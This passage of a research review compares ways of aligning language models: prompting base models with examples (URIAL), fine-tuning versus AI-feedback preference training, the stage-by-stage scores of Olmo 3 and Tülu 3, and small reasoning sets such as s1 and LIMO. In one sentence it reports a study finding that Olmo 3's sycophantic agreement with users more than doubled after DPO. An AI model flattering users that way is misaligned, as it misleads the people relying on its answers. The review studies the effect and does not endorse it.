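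MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by type of question and applies no repetition penalty. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a penalty of 1.15. Under these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The score without examples depended heavily on the settings, especially temperature. With URIAL, nearly all settings gave similar scores, except for a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. The instruct version did well under all the settings.

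If each sampled token had a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 200-token answer would stay on course only 13% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities so that even fairly random sampling produces good text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a repeat of the *Nudging* experiment with Llama-3-70B on Lin and colleagues' test prompts. In this experiment, a small tuned model supplies words where the base model is unsure. The researchers conclude that a few stylistic tokens are enough to concentrate the base model's probabilities as tuning does. The experiment measured how concentrated the predictions were, not how good the answers were.

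URIAL's three examples made a larger difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a preference test against GPT-4 Turbo, than on the first-turn score, where they added only 0.4 points. With the same decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% with no examples and 8.2% with URIAL. The decoding settings can make a base model's answers passable to a judge who sees them alone, but examples still help a good deal when the judge compares them with a strong assistant's.

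### Mismatched questions and answers

In classification tasks, a model can often learn almost as much from examples with random labels as from examples with correct labels. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this also holds for open-ended answers by altering URIAL's three examples, which in their version concern renewable energy, a grade-school maths problem and deep-frying a turkey. The table gives first-turn scores.

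| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone worked nearly as well as complete examples, which suggests that a prompt of three examples mostly shows the model what an answer looks like. Answers in the wrong style lowered performance the most. Answers in a suitable style gave no benefit when they were paired with the wrong questions, so the model also responds to whether an answer addresses its question. With six examples, moving each answer to the next question cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13.

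The general instructions in URIAL made no clear difference to MT-Bench scores. They may still be important for refusing harmful requests. MT-Bench has no category for such refusals, and the examples in this version do not demonstrate them.

### More examples in the prompt

Newer base models can read much longer prompts. Mistral-7B-v0.2 has room for about 50 examples and Llama-3.1-8B for over 200. Zhao and colleagues filled this space with random demonstrations from Instruct-SkillMix, the set of 4,000 machine-written demonstrations mentioned earlier in connection with checkpoint selection. First-turn scores rose with up to 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off below the scores of the instruct versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell slightly beyond 100 examples. Second-turn scores declined as the team added more of these single-turn examples, and eventually fell below the base model's score with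 no examples.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 show a similar plateau. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 3.0% with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. Random SkillMix examples also did better than URIAL's hand-written ones, which gave 7.3%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses it as both the reference system and the basis of the judge, so a shared style may have helped the SkillMix examples.

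On MT-Bench, choosing the examples worked better than simply adding more. The team tried each of 100 SkillMix demonstrations as a fourth example and kept the one with the highest first-turn score, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth.

| Prompt for Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench, first turn | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.95 | 7.3% |
| URIAL and one chosen example | 7.61 | 8.6% |
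| URIAL and two chosen examples | 7.77 | 8.2% |
| URIAL and three chosen examples | 7.81 | 8.2% |

Three chosen examples closed about two-thirds of the first-turn gap to the instruct version. This probably overstates the improvement, because the team chose the examples by their scores on the same 80 questions, although with a different judge model. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, which the team did not use to choose the examples, was only about one percentage point. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, one chosen example raised the MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.52, and adding a second and third did not raise it further.

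### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Official instruct versions are trained on far more data than a prompt can hold. To compare the methods on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on SkillMix sets the same size as those in the prompts, starting with three examples. They then increased the fine-tuning sets to all 4,000 examples.

On first turns, prompting and SFT gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 nearly the same score with up to 50 examples, and SFT continued to improve beyond that. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompted score. A few examples in a prompt can therefore work as well as thousands of training examples if the aim is a good first answer and the base model is strong enough.

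The team was surprised that SFT worked at all with three examples. This may be partly because the training used a low learning rate and few updates, and because the base models already scored above 6 without any examples.

SFT clearly led on second turns. Its score rose with more data and came close to the instruct version's for Mistral-7B-v0.2, even though every SkillMix demonstration has only one turn. The lack of follow-up turns in the demonstrations therefore hurt a prompted model much more than a fine-tuned one. Zhao and colleagues think that in-context learning overfits to the style of the examples in the prompt. They also found that URIAL noticeably changed the base model's predictions only for the first few tokens of an answer, whereas SFT on just three examples changed them throughout.

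Example quality affected both methods. Demonstrations from Evol-Instruct, another machine-written set, gave lower scores than SkillMix whether the team put them in a prompt or trained on them. SkillMix's lead under SFT was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, so a better base model may partly make up for weaker demonstrations. The effect of quality agrees with LIMA's emphasis on choosing demonstrations well, but the continuing gains from SFT count against the idea that a few dozen are enough.

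### Tests on newer base models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, used the fact that examples mainly affect the start of an answer. Their method keeps the examples in the prompt for the first ten tokens, then removes them and inserts a stored internal state from the first stage. It was more than five times as fast as ordinary prompting, and they report that it performed comparably to the base models' official tuned versions. However, they tested only single requests on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B-v0.1, so the study doesn't cover the newer models and follow-up requests on which URIAL lost most.

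A low score for a prompted base model may reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave 2025 base models four worked maths examples and then started the answer with a short cue. The cue "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 52% to 83%. Gains across four Olmo and Qwen3 base models ranged from 16 to 43 points, while a cue added less than two points to the score of Olmo's instruct version.

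*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a sampling algorithm that spends more computation on each answer and brings base models close to versions trained by reinforcement learning on some reasoning tests. For factual recall, the base model may be better. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares a base model that completed statements with its instruct version, which answered questions with the help of a detailed prompt and examples. The base model did better on every type of fact tested.

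These results cover maths, reasoning and recall, so they don't show whether a prompted base model makes a good assistant. Without examples in the prompt, the gap between base and instruct models is still very large. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists reference scores on Arena-Hard, another test with a judge model, of 0.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 49.2% for its official instruct version. Researchers still use examples to get usable answers from base models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for instance, uses three-example prompts in place of post-training to get answers from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 base models.

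No one seems to have repeated the full URIAL comparison with a 2025 or 2026 base model, giving it two-turn examples and testing it against the official instruct version. A repeat would also need better measures than MT-Bench alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that its developers dislike the style of models that do well on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and similar tests, but that a small laboratory benefits from the attention high scores bring.

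## One base model trained with demonstrations and with feedback

Comparing a prompted base model with its official instruct version keeps pretraining constant, but it doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference. LIMA's preference test couldn't show this either, because the RLHF-trained assistants it was compared with had different base models. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) trained several base models on one set of prompts, with and without a feedback stage. They found that good enough demonstrations made the feedback nearly redundant. But in the scores published after each training stage for two open assistants, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the later stages brought large gains on some tests, even after millions of demonstrations.

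### Demonstrations and preferences from the same models

Sharma and colleagues, at Stanford University and Toyota Research Institute, asked whether a strong language model is more useful for writing demonstrations or for comparing answers. Their study tests reinforcement learning from AI feedback rather than RLHF, because all the feedback comes from models. They call the model that writes the demonstrations the *teacher* and the model that picks the better of two answers the *critic*.

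The prompts were about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, the conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The dataset already had answers from GPT-3.5, and the team had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in four ways:

| Treatment | Demonstrations | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | GPT-3.5's answers to all prompts | none |
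| Weak teacher, then feedback | GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of prompts | a strong critic's choices on the other 90% |
| Strong teacher | GPT-4's or Claude's answers to all prompts | none |
| Strong teacher, then feedback | GPT-4's or Claude's answers to 10% of prompts | the same model's choices on the other 90% |

For the feedback stage, the team paired an answer from the teacher with one from the partly trained model, and the critic chose between them. They then trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to prompt $x$, the loss is:

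$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability it gave before the feedback stage. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely than before and the rejected one less likely. The setting $\beta$, which was 0.05 in this study, controls how far the probabilities have to move to reduce the loss by a given amount. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if the preferred response becomes a million times more likely and the rejected one a million times less likely. Small changes per token can add up to a shift that large, since raising the probability of every token by 5% makes a response of about 280 tokens a million times more likely.

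### What the feedback added

The team tested the models on the original AlpacaEval, which compares each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained assistant that LIMA roughly matched. The judge model had to pick a winner for every prompt.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, adding feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic, where the gain was much smaller. For every base model, SFT on the stronger model's answers, without feedback, matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by feedback. When the stronger model provided both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback gave little or no benefit over SFT on its answers to all the prompts.

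The paper shows most win rates only in bar charts, but it gives some exact figures for Mistral 7B. DPO with GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by 14.4 points over the model tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. The paper puts SFT on GPT-4's answers about 20 points ahead, but the wording leaves unclear whether that is relative to the same model or to a version trained with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Either way, the gain is larger than DPO's. PPO added at most 3.4 points, which Sharma and colleagues think may reflect their limited computing budget.

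In a preliminary experiment more directly relevant to LIMA, the team tuned Llama 7B on growing shares of the prompts. Its win rate rose quickly at first, then changed little between 10% and 100%, so about 4,600 demonstrations were nearly as good as 46,000 under this judge. The team notes that this agrees with Zhou and colleagues, and for this reason used only 10% of the prompts for SFT before the feedback stage. As with LIMA's own ablations, accuracy may still have been improving as demonstrations were added.

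### How much depended on the base model

To find out why feedback helped Llama 7B so little, the team swapped the preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on GPT-4's choices between answers collected with the other. The table gives the win rates against text-davinci-003.

| Base model | Choices from Llama 7B's data | Choices from Mistral 7B's data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
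| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Using the other model's data changed the win rate by 2.6 points, which is within sampling error, while changing the base model changed it by 23.5 points. The swap involves only two base models, but it makes poor preference data an unlikely reason for Llama 7B's small gain. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model's internal representations may limit how much it can learn from preferences, though the swap doesn't test this.

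### Why imitation did as well

Sharma and colleagues illustrate another explanation with a simulated choice among 100 actions, which stand for possible answers ranked by quality. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks around the 40th. One learner imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another starts from the student and learns from 500,000 comparisons between the student's own actions. The imitator's actions vary more in quality but are better on average.

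The feedback learner does worse because it can only reweight what the student already does. With $\pi_s(a)$ for the student's probability of taking action $a$ and $r(a)$ for the learned reward, its new probability is:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The simulation uses a $\beta$ of 0.1. Suppose the student is 5,000 times less likely to give an excellent answer than a mediocre one, and the excellent answer's reward is higher by 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the excellent answer over the mediocre one by about 148, which still leaves the excellent answer about 34 times less likely. The learned reward is also least reliable for excellent answers, since they hardly appear in the comparisons.

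This explanation only partly fits the real experiment, in which one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it probably preferred its own answer in most pairs. The model would then have learned little from those choices that it couldn't have learned by imitating GPT-4's answers. Feedback might have added more if the model's answers had sometimes beaten GPT-4's.

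The judging may also have favoured SFT. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, chose the preferred answers for the feedback and judged the final test, which didn't correct for length. The team deliberately used the same model as critic and judge to give feedback its best chance, and were surprised that SFT still did as well. But SFT on GPT-4's answers teaches GPT-4's style directly, and GPT-4 may favour its own style when judging. The study has no human judges or objective benchmarks that could show how much this mattered.

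The result also doesn't show that an assistant can do without RLHF, since OpenAI had used it to train GPT-4. The researchers also warn against applying their findings to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, and they may prefer more detailed answers than they would bother to write. For a language model, comparing two long answers can take more computation than writing one. Human preferences can therefore add something that human demonstrations lack, even if GPT-4's preferences add little to its demonstrations.

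### The size of Olmo 3's post-training

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from AI2. AI2 released the data and checkpoints for each training stage, so each stage's contribution is easier to see than for a commercial assistant. The Instruct version, designed for ordinary conversation, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on a mixture of chat, maths and code.

Before the SFT stage, the seven-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,268,468 demonstrations of long reasoning, many of them different solutions to the same problems. The SFT stage used 2,152,112 prompts, over 2,000 times as many as LIMA, bringing the total to about 4.4 million demonstrations before the feedback stage. About 302,000 of the SFT prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, 270,000 were maths problems and 329,000 were coding tasks. The DPO stage used another 259,922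 prompts. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between early post-training, which used relatively little curated data, and the massive pipelines of current models.

Post-training now takes more resources too. It took about 9 of the 56 days needed to produce the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including repeated runs to choose settings. That is a share of elapsed time, so it isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's figure of less than 2%, which is a share of computation. Still, OpenAI's argument that post-training is too small to teach much is weaker for a pipeline of this size.

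The content of the demonstrations determined which test scores improved. In an experiment with the older OLMo 2 base model, the developers started with a mix of 100,000 demonstrations and added one category at a time. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2 but barely changed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding maths demonstrations raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. Jha and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared LIMA's demonstrations with MosaicML's.

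### Olmo 3's scores after each stage

The scores below are for the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are length-controlled. IFBench and IFEval both test whether a model follows explicit constraints, but the developers used IFEval during development and kept IFBench unseen. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Skill | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
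|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Maths | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The later stages improved chat and maths most. DPO almost doubled the chat score, and both stages raised the maths scores considerably. Code improved mainly during reinforcement learning, and instruction following improved by about four or five points in total. MMLU rose by only two points, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis with respect to knowledge.

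Reinforcement learning, the last training stage, raised the maths scores but lowered the AlpacaEval chat score. The trade-off was larger for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9 while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

The preference data came from models here too. For many pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, without using a judge. For others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models. The developers first tried to improve these judged pairs with a better judge and newer models, but saw no gain. They suspect that nearly all the answers had become good, so the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. The method worked once they made sure each pair included a clearly worse answer.

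Part of DPO's gain could therefore come from imitating the larger Qwen3 model, as Sharma and colleagues' results would suggest. Fine-tuning the Instruct model on the preferred answers alone would show how much the rejected answers contribute. *Olmo 3* argues that, for its reasoning model, pairs of preferred and rejected answers add something that SFT cannot.

The preference stage can also add unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after DPO, the stage that improved the chat score most, and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophancy than training only on the Qwen3 pairs.

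### The same base model with different demonstrations

Olmo 3 Think comes from the same seven-billion-parameter base model and writes out long reasoning before it answers. It suggests that the other model's stage-by-stage scores are misleading. Those scores seem to show that two million demonstrations left that model poor at competition maths until feedback and reinforcement learning improved it.

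| Test | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, final | Think, after SFT | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.2 |

After SFT alone, the Think model did better on maths, code and even chat than the finished Instruct model. Its later stages added only seven points on AIME 2025 and less than one on MATH, though they added ten on IFEval. For this base model, the kind of demonstrations affected maths and code more than the feedback stages did. The two models don't use equal compute, since the Think model can write up to 32,000 tokens for each answer. Its demonstrations also came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose developers had trained them with reinforcement learning.

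The Instruct model had a low starting score even though its SFT stage began from the Think model after SFT. *Olmo 3* reports that this head start raised an early Instruct model's MATH score by 5.6 points and its AlpacaEval score by 0.1. But learning to answer briefly lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 57.6% to 7.2%. The model may have forgotten some of its skill, but much of the drop probably came from answering without long reasoning. If so, some of the later gains on AIME 2025 restored an ability the model already had. *Olmo 3* also notes that MATH and AIME scores rise with response length, so a higher score after a training stage doesn't directly measure what that stage taught.

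Some evidence suggests that preference training does more than help a model use its existing ability reliably. The developers gave the Think model up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. DPO raised this score even with 32 attempts. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, the gain should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out this explanation, because the model before DPO might have solved the remaining problems once in several hundred attempts.

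### Tülu 3 on a much larger base model

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for an earlier AI2 recipe with the same order of stages, applied to Llama 3.1 405B Base without a reasoning stage beforehand. The last column gives scores for Meta's own instruct version of that base model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Meta's instruct version |
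|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 38.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

DPO again produced most of the gain in chat, but the later stages added much less on other tests. AlpacaEval accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the ten-test average. The average of the other nine tests rose by only 1.2 points after SFT, perhaps partly because the larger model was already close to the maximum on GSM8K and HumanEval+ by then. Lambert and colleagues' reinforcement learning was also narrower, rewarding only answers that a program could verify.

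After SFT alone, Tülu 3 averaged only 1.5 points below Meta's finished assistant. Demonstrations were enough to come close to a full commercial pipeline on most of these tests, although AI2 used far more than 1,000. Nous Hermes 3, another assistant built on the same base model, averaged 73.5, so post-training can also produce noticeably worse results.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares 1,000 chosen demonstrations with a full RLHF pipeline on a current base model. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does, though one may exist. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) includes LIMA's demonstrations and larger training sets such as Alpaca, but it examines SFT, not feedback.

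An older result comes closer: Meta's Llama-2-Chat scored higher on AlpacaEval than the same base model tuned on LIMA's demonstrations. But that comparison changes the number of demonstrations, their content and the use of feedback all at once. Separating them would take at least four models built on one base:

| | No feedback | Same feedback and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen demonstrations | A | B |
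| Full set of demonstrations | C | D |

Comparing A with C would show what the other demonstrations add, and comparing A with B would show what feedback adds to a LIMA-style model, which Zhou and colleagues never measured. If B came close to D, a developer could skip most of the demonstrations but would still need the feedback. The experiment would need both human preference tests and objective benchmarks, because Olmo 3's chat and maths scores moved so differently.

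Olmo 3 would be a practical choice for this experiment. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists released checkpoints for Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without any SFT. A researcher would mainly need to train the two models that start from 1,000 demonstrations. However, AI2 deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the 100-billion-token mix for the second of the base model's three training stages. Even model A would have been trained on far more than 1,000 examples of how an assistant answers, so its success would be weaker evidence for small sets than LIMA's was. The experiment would be cleaner if it started from an Olmo 3 checkpoint saved before that data was added.

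## Thousand-example reasoning sets against models trained by reinforcement learning

LIMA's demonstrations taught Llama-3-8B to chat but left it poor at grade-school maths. Two papers applied the same approach to competition mathematics, using long worked solutions instead of chat answers. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 solutions, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 800. Both report better maths scores than o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. However, both started from a model that had already been through post-training, and both took their solutions from other companies' reasoning models. The results show that a developer can bring out reasoning with about a thousand examples once such models exist.

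### Choosing s1's 1,000 questions

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems found online. The rest included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams, and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, answered every question and supplied its *reasoning trace*, the long working-out it writes before an answer. The team then cut the pool in three steps:

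1. **Quality.** They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They took 384 of the final 1,000 directly from sources they trusted.
2. **Difficulty.** They dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 assistants could solve, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by field. The team repeatedly drew a field at random and then a question from it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 fields.

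Geometry and number theory are the largest fields, but the set also has 41 biology questions and 32 on quantum theory. Claude judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The team kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. Since nearly half the solutions were judged wrong, a model that improves by imitating them has probably learned a way of working through problems rather than mathematical facts.

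The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant from Alibaba, on this set in 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used a technique called *budget forcing* while the model was answering. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the interruption and finds three. With up to four such interruptions, the AIME 2024 score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%.

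That is two more problems out of 30. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that the apparent link between longer thinking and better scores comes largely from the other half of the method, which cuts off reasoning at a maximum length. A low limit reduces scores, so raising it looks like progress. By contrast, models that learn to think longer during reinforcement learning surpass their earlier best scores.

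### Choosing LIMO's 800 solutions

The LIMO project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists an original set of 817 examples and a new set of 800, released in July 2025 with an updated paper. The description here follows the newer version.

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of maths problems. They first discarded any that a seven-billion-parameter maths model solved within four attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a stronger model, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept those it solved one to three times. This left 2,125 hard problems. That model, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B each wrote several solutions, and a simple program scored them:

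- length counted for 30% of the score;
- words such as "perhaps" and "might" for 25%;
- connectives such as "therefore" and "since" for 25%;
- words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%.

The team kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, then selected the 800 best of those. They again fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, making 15 passes through the data.

### The published scores

MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. The scores are percentages from the two papers. The s1.1 version uses the same questions as s1, with new traces by DeepSeek R1.

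| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1's figures | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LIMO's figures | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | far more than 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

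*s1* reports in its abstract that its model beats o1-preview on competition maths "by up to 27%". This is a relative figure for AIME 2024, where the lead is 12 percentage points, or fewer than four problems. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 25 points. The 7.5-point lead on MATH500 is much more certain, with a margin of about 4. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview leads s1 by 14 points, with a margin of about 9. The model trained on the small set therefore caught up with an RL-trained model in mathematics but not in science.

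DeepSeek R1 scores well above all the small-set models on AIME 2024. o1-preview was also a fairly weak baseline by the time the papers appeared, since OpenAI's full o1 had already scored 74.4% on the same test.

### Does careful selection matter?

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their 1,000 examples with other sets drawn from the same pool of 59,000, all without the added "Wait". On AIME 2024, the model trained on their set scored 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 random examples, 26.7% for a set chosen only for diversity, and 53.3% for the full pool. They conclude that combining the three criteria is essential. The model trained on the full pool solved one more problem but took 56 times as much computing to train. The 95% interval for that difference in score runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test is too small to show whether the other 58,000 examples help.

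Ye and colleagues tested their scoring rule on 500 problems, each with several correct solutions. They sorted the solutions into five quality levels, and models trained on higher levels performed better. The levels may also differ in solution length, which is part of the score, and in which of the three models wrote the solutions. In another experiment, they varied the problems and had DeepSeek R1 solve all of them. Training on past AIME problems instead of easy ones raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Harder problems may make better training data, but the AIME problems also came from the same competition as the test.

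The number of examples mattered more than LIMO's title suggests. AIME 2024 accuracy was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. Returns diminished, as Ye and colleagues emphasise, but the largest set gave the best model, even though each enlargement added solutions rated lower than those already included.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested the public models on AIME 2024 with eight attempts at each problem. They also tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on R1 traces from a large public collection, after removing those with wrong answers. They sorted the 30 problems by difficulty, with ten in the medium group and twelve in the hard group.

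| Model | Reasoning examples | All problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 14.6 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 35.8 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.3 | 91.3 | 31.3 |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 53.8 | 87.5 | 28.1 |
| Sun's mixed R1 traces | 1,000 | 55.7 | 93.4 | 28.4 |
| Sun's mixed R1 traces | 10,000 | 66.7 | 97.5 | 52.1 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 71.7 | 97.5 | 64.6 |
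| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | not disclosed | 75.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | far more than 800,000 | 78.8 | 98.8 | 78.1 |

The mixed traces did as well as the two curated sets. Sets drawn from a single branch of mathematics scored between 51.0% and 58.6%, so even 1,000 calculus traces produced most of the gain. The traces were partly selected, since the published tables label them as long, and a set chosen to be unlike the AIME problems scored only 49.6%. For long traces that were not chosen to differ from the AIME problems, the elaborate filtering seems to have added little.

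In the retest, s1 scored about 20 points below its published result. Sun and colleagues suggest that a single run may have inflated the original figure. Budget forcing could account for a few more points of the gap.

The retest also contradicts LIMO's claim that training on 800 examples beats training on 114,000. Ye and colleagues trained the comparison model themselves on the larger set, OpenThoughts. It scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 and 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, where the starting model scored higher. The public OpenThinker model, which the OpenThoughts team trained from the same starting model on about 114,000 examples, scored 64.2% on AIME 2024 in the retest and has a published GPQA score of 61.6%. Ye and colleagues therefore probably used the larger set poorly when they trained their comparison model.

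### What the small sets did not teach

Medium problems went from mostly unsolved to mostly solved with 1,000 traces, and hard ones improved gradually as the number of traces grew. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by the number of steps. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, the chance of solving the whole problem is:

$$P(\text{solved}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

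A model can be able to solve each step of a problem and still usually fail the whole problem. When one hard geometry problem was split into four parts, LIMO solved them in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 19% on the full problem, which LIMO solved once in eight attempts. QwQ-32B was weak only on the last part, which it solved in 87.5% of attempts, and it solved the full problem six times.

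Given enough attempts, models tuned on small sets can solve most of the problems that models trained by reinforcement learning solve. One model tuned on 1,000 geometry traces solved 90% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, while R1 reached 90% in eight. This supports the view that much of the ability was already within the model's reach before tuning. R1's greater reliability still matters, because a user normally wants the first answer to be right.

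*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning mostly reduced the number of distinct wrong solution paths, while supervised fine-tuning increased the number of distinct correct ones. If that also holds for sets of 1,000 examples, fine-tuning does somewhat more than make the model choose the best approach it already has.

### The starting model and the writers of the solutions

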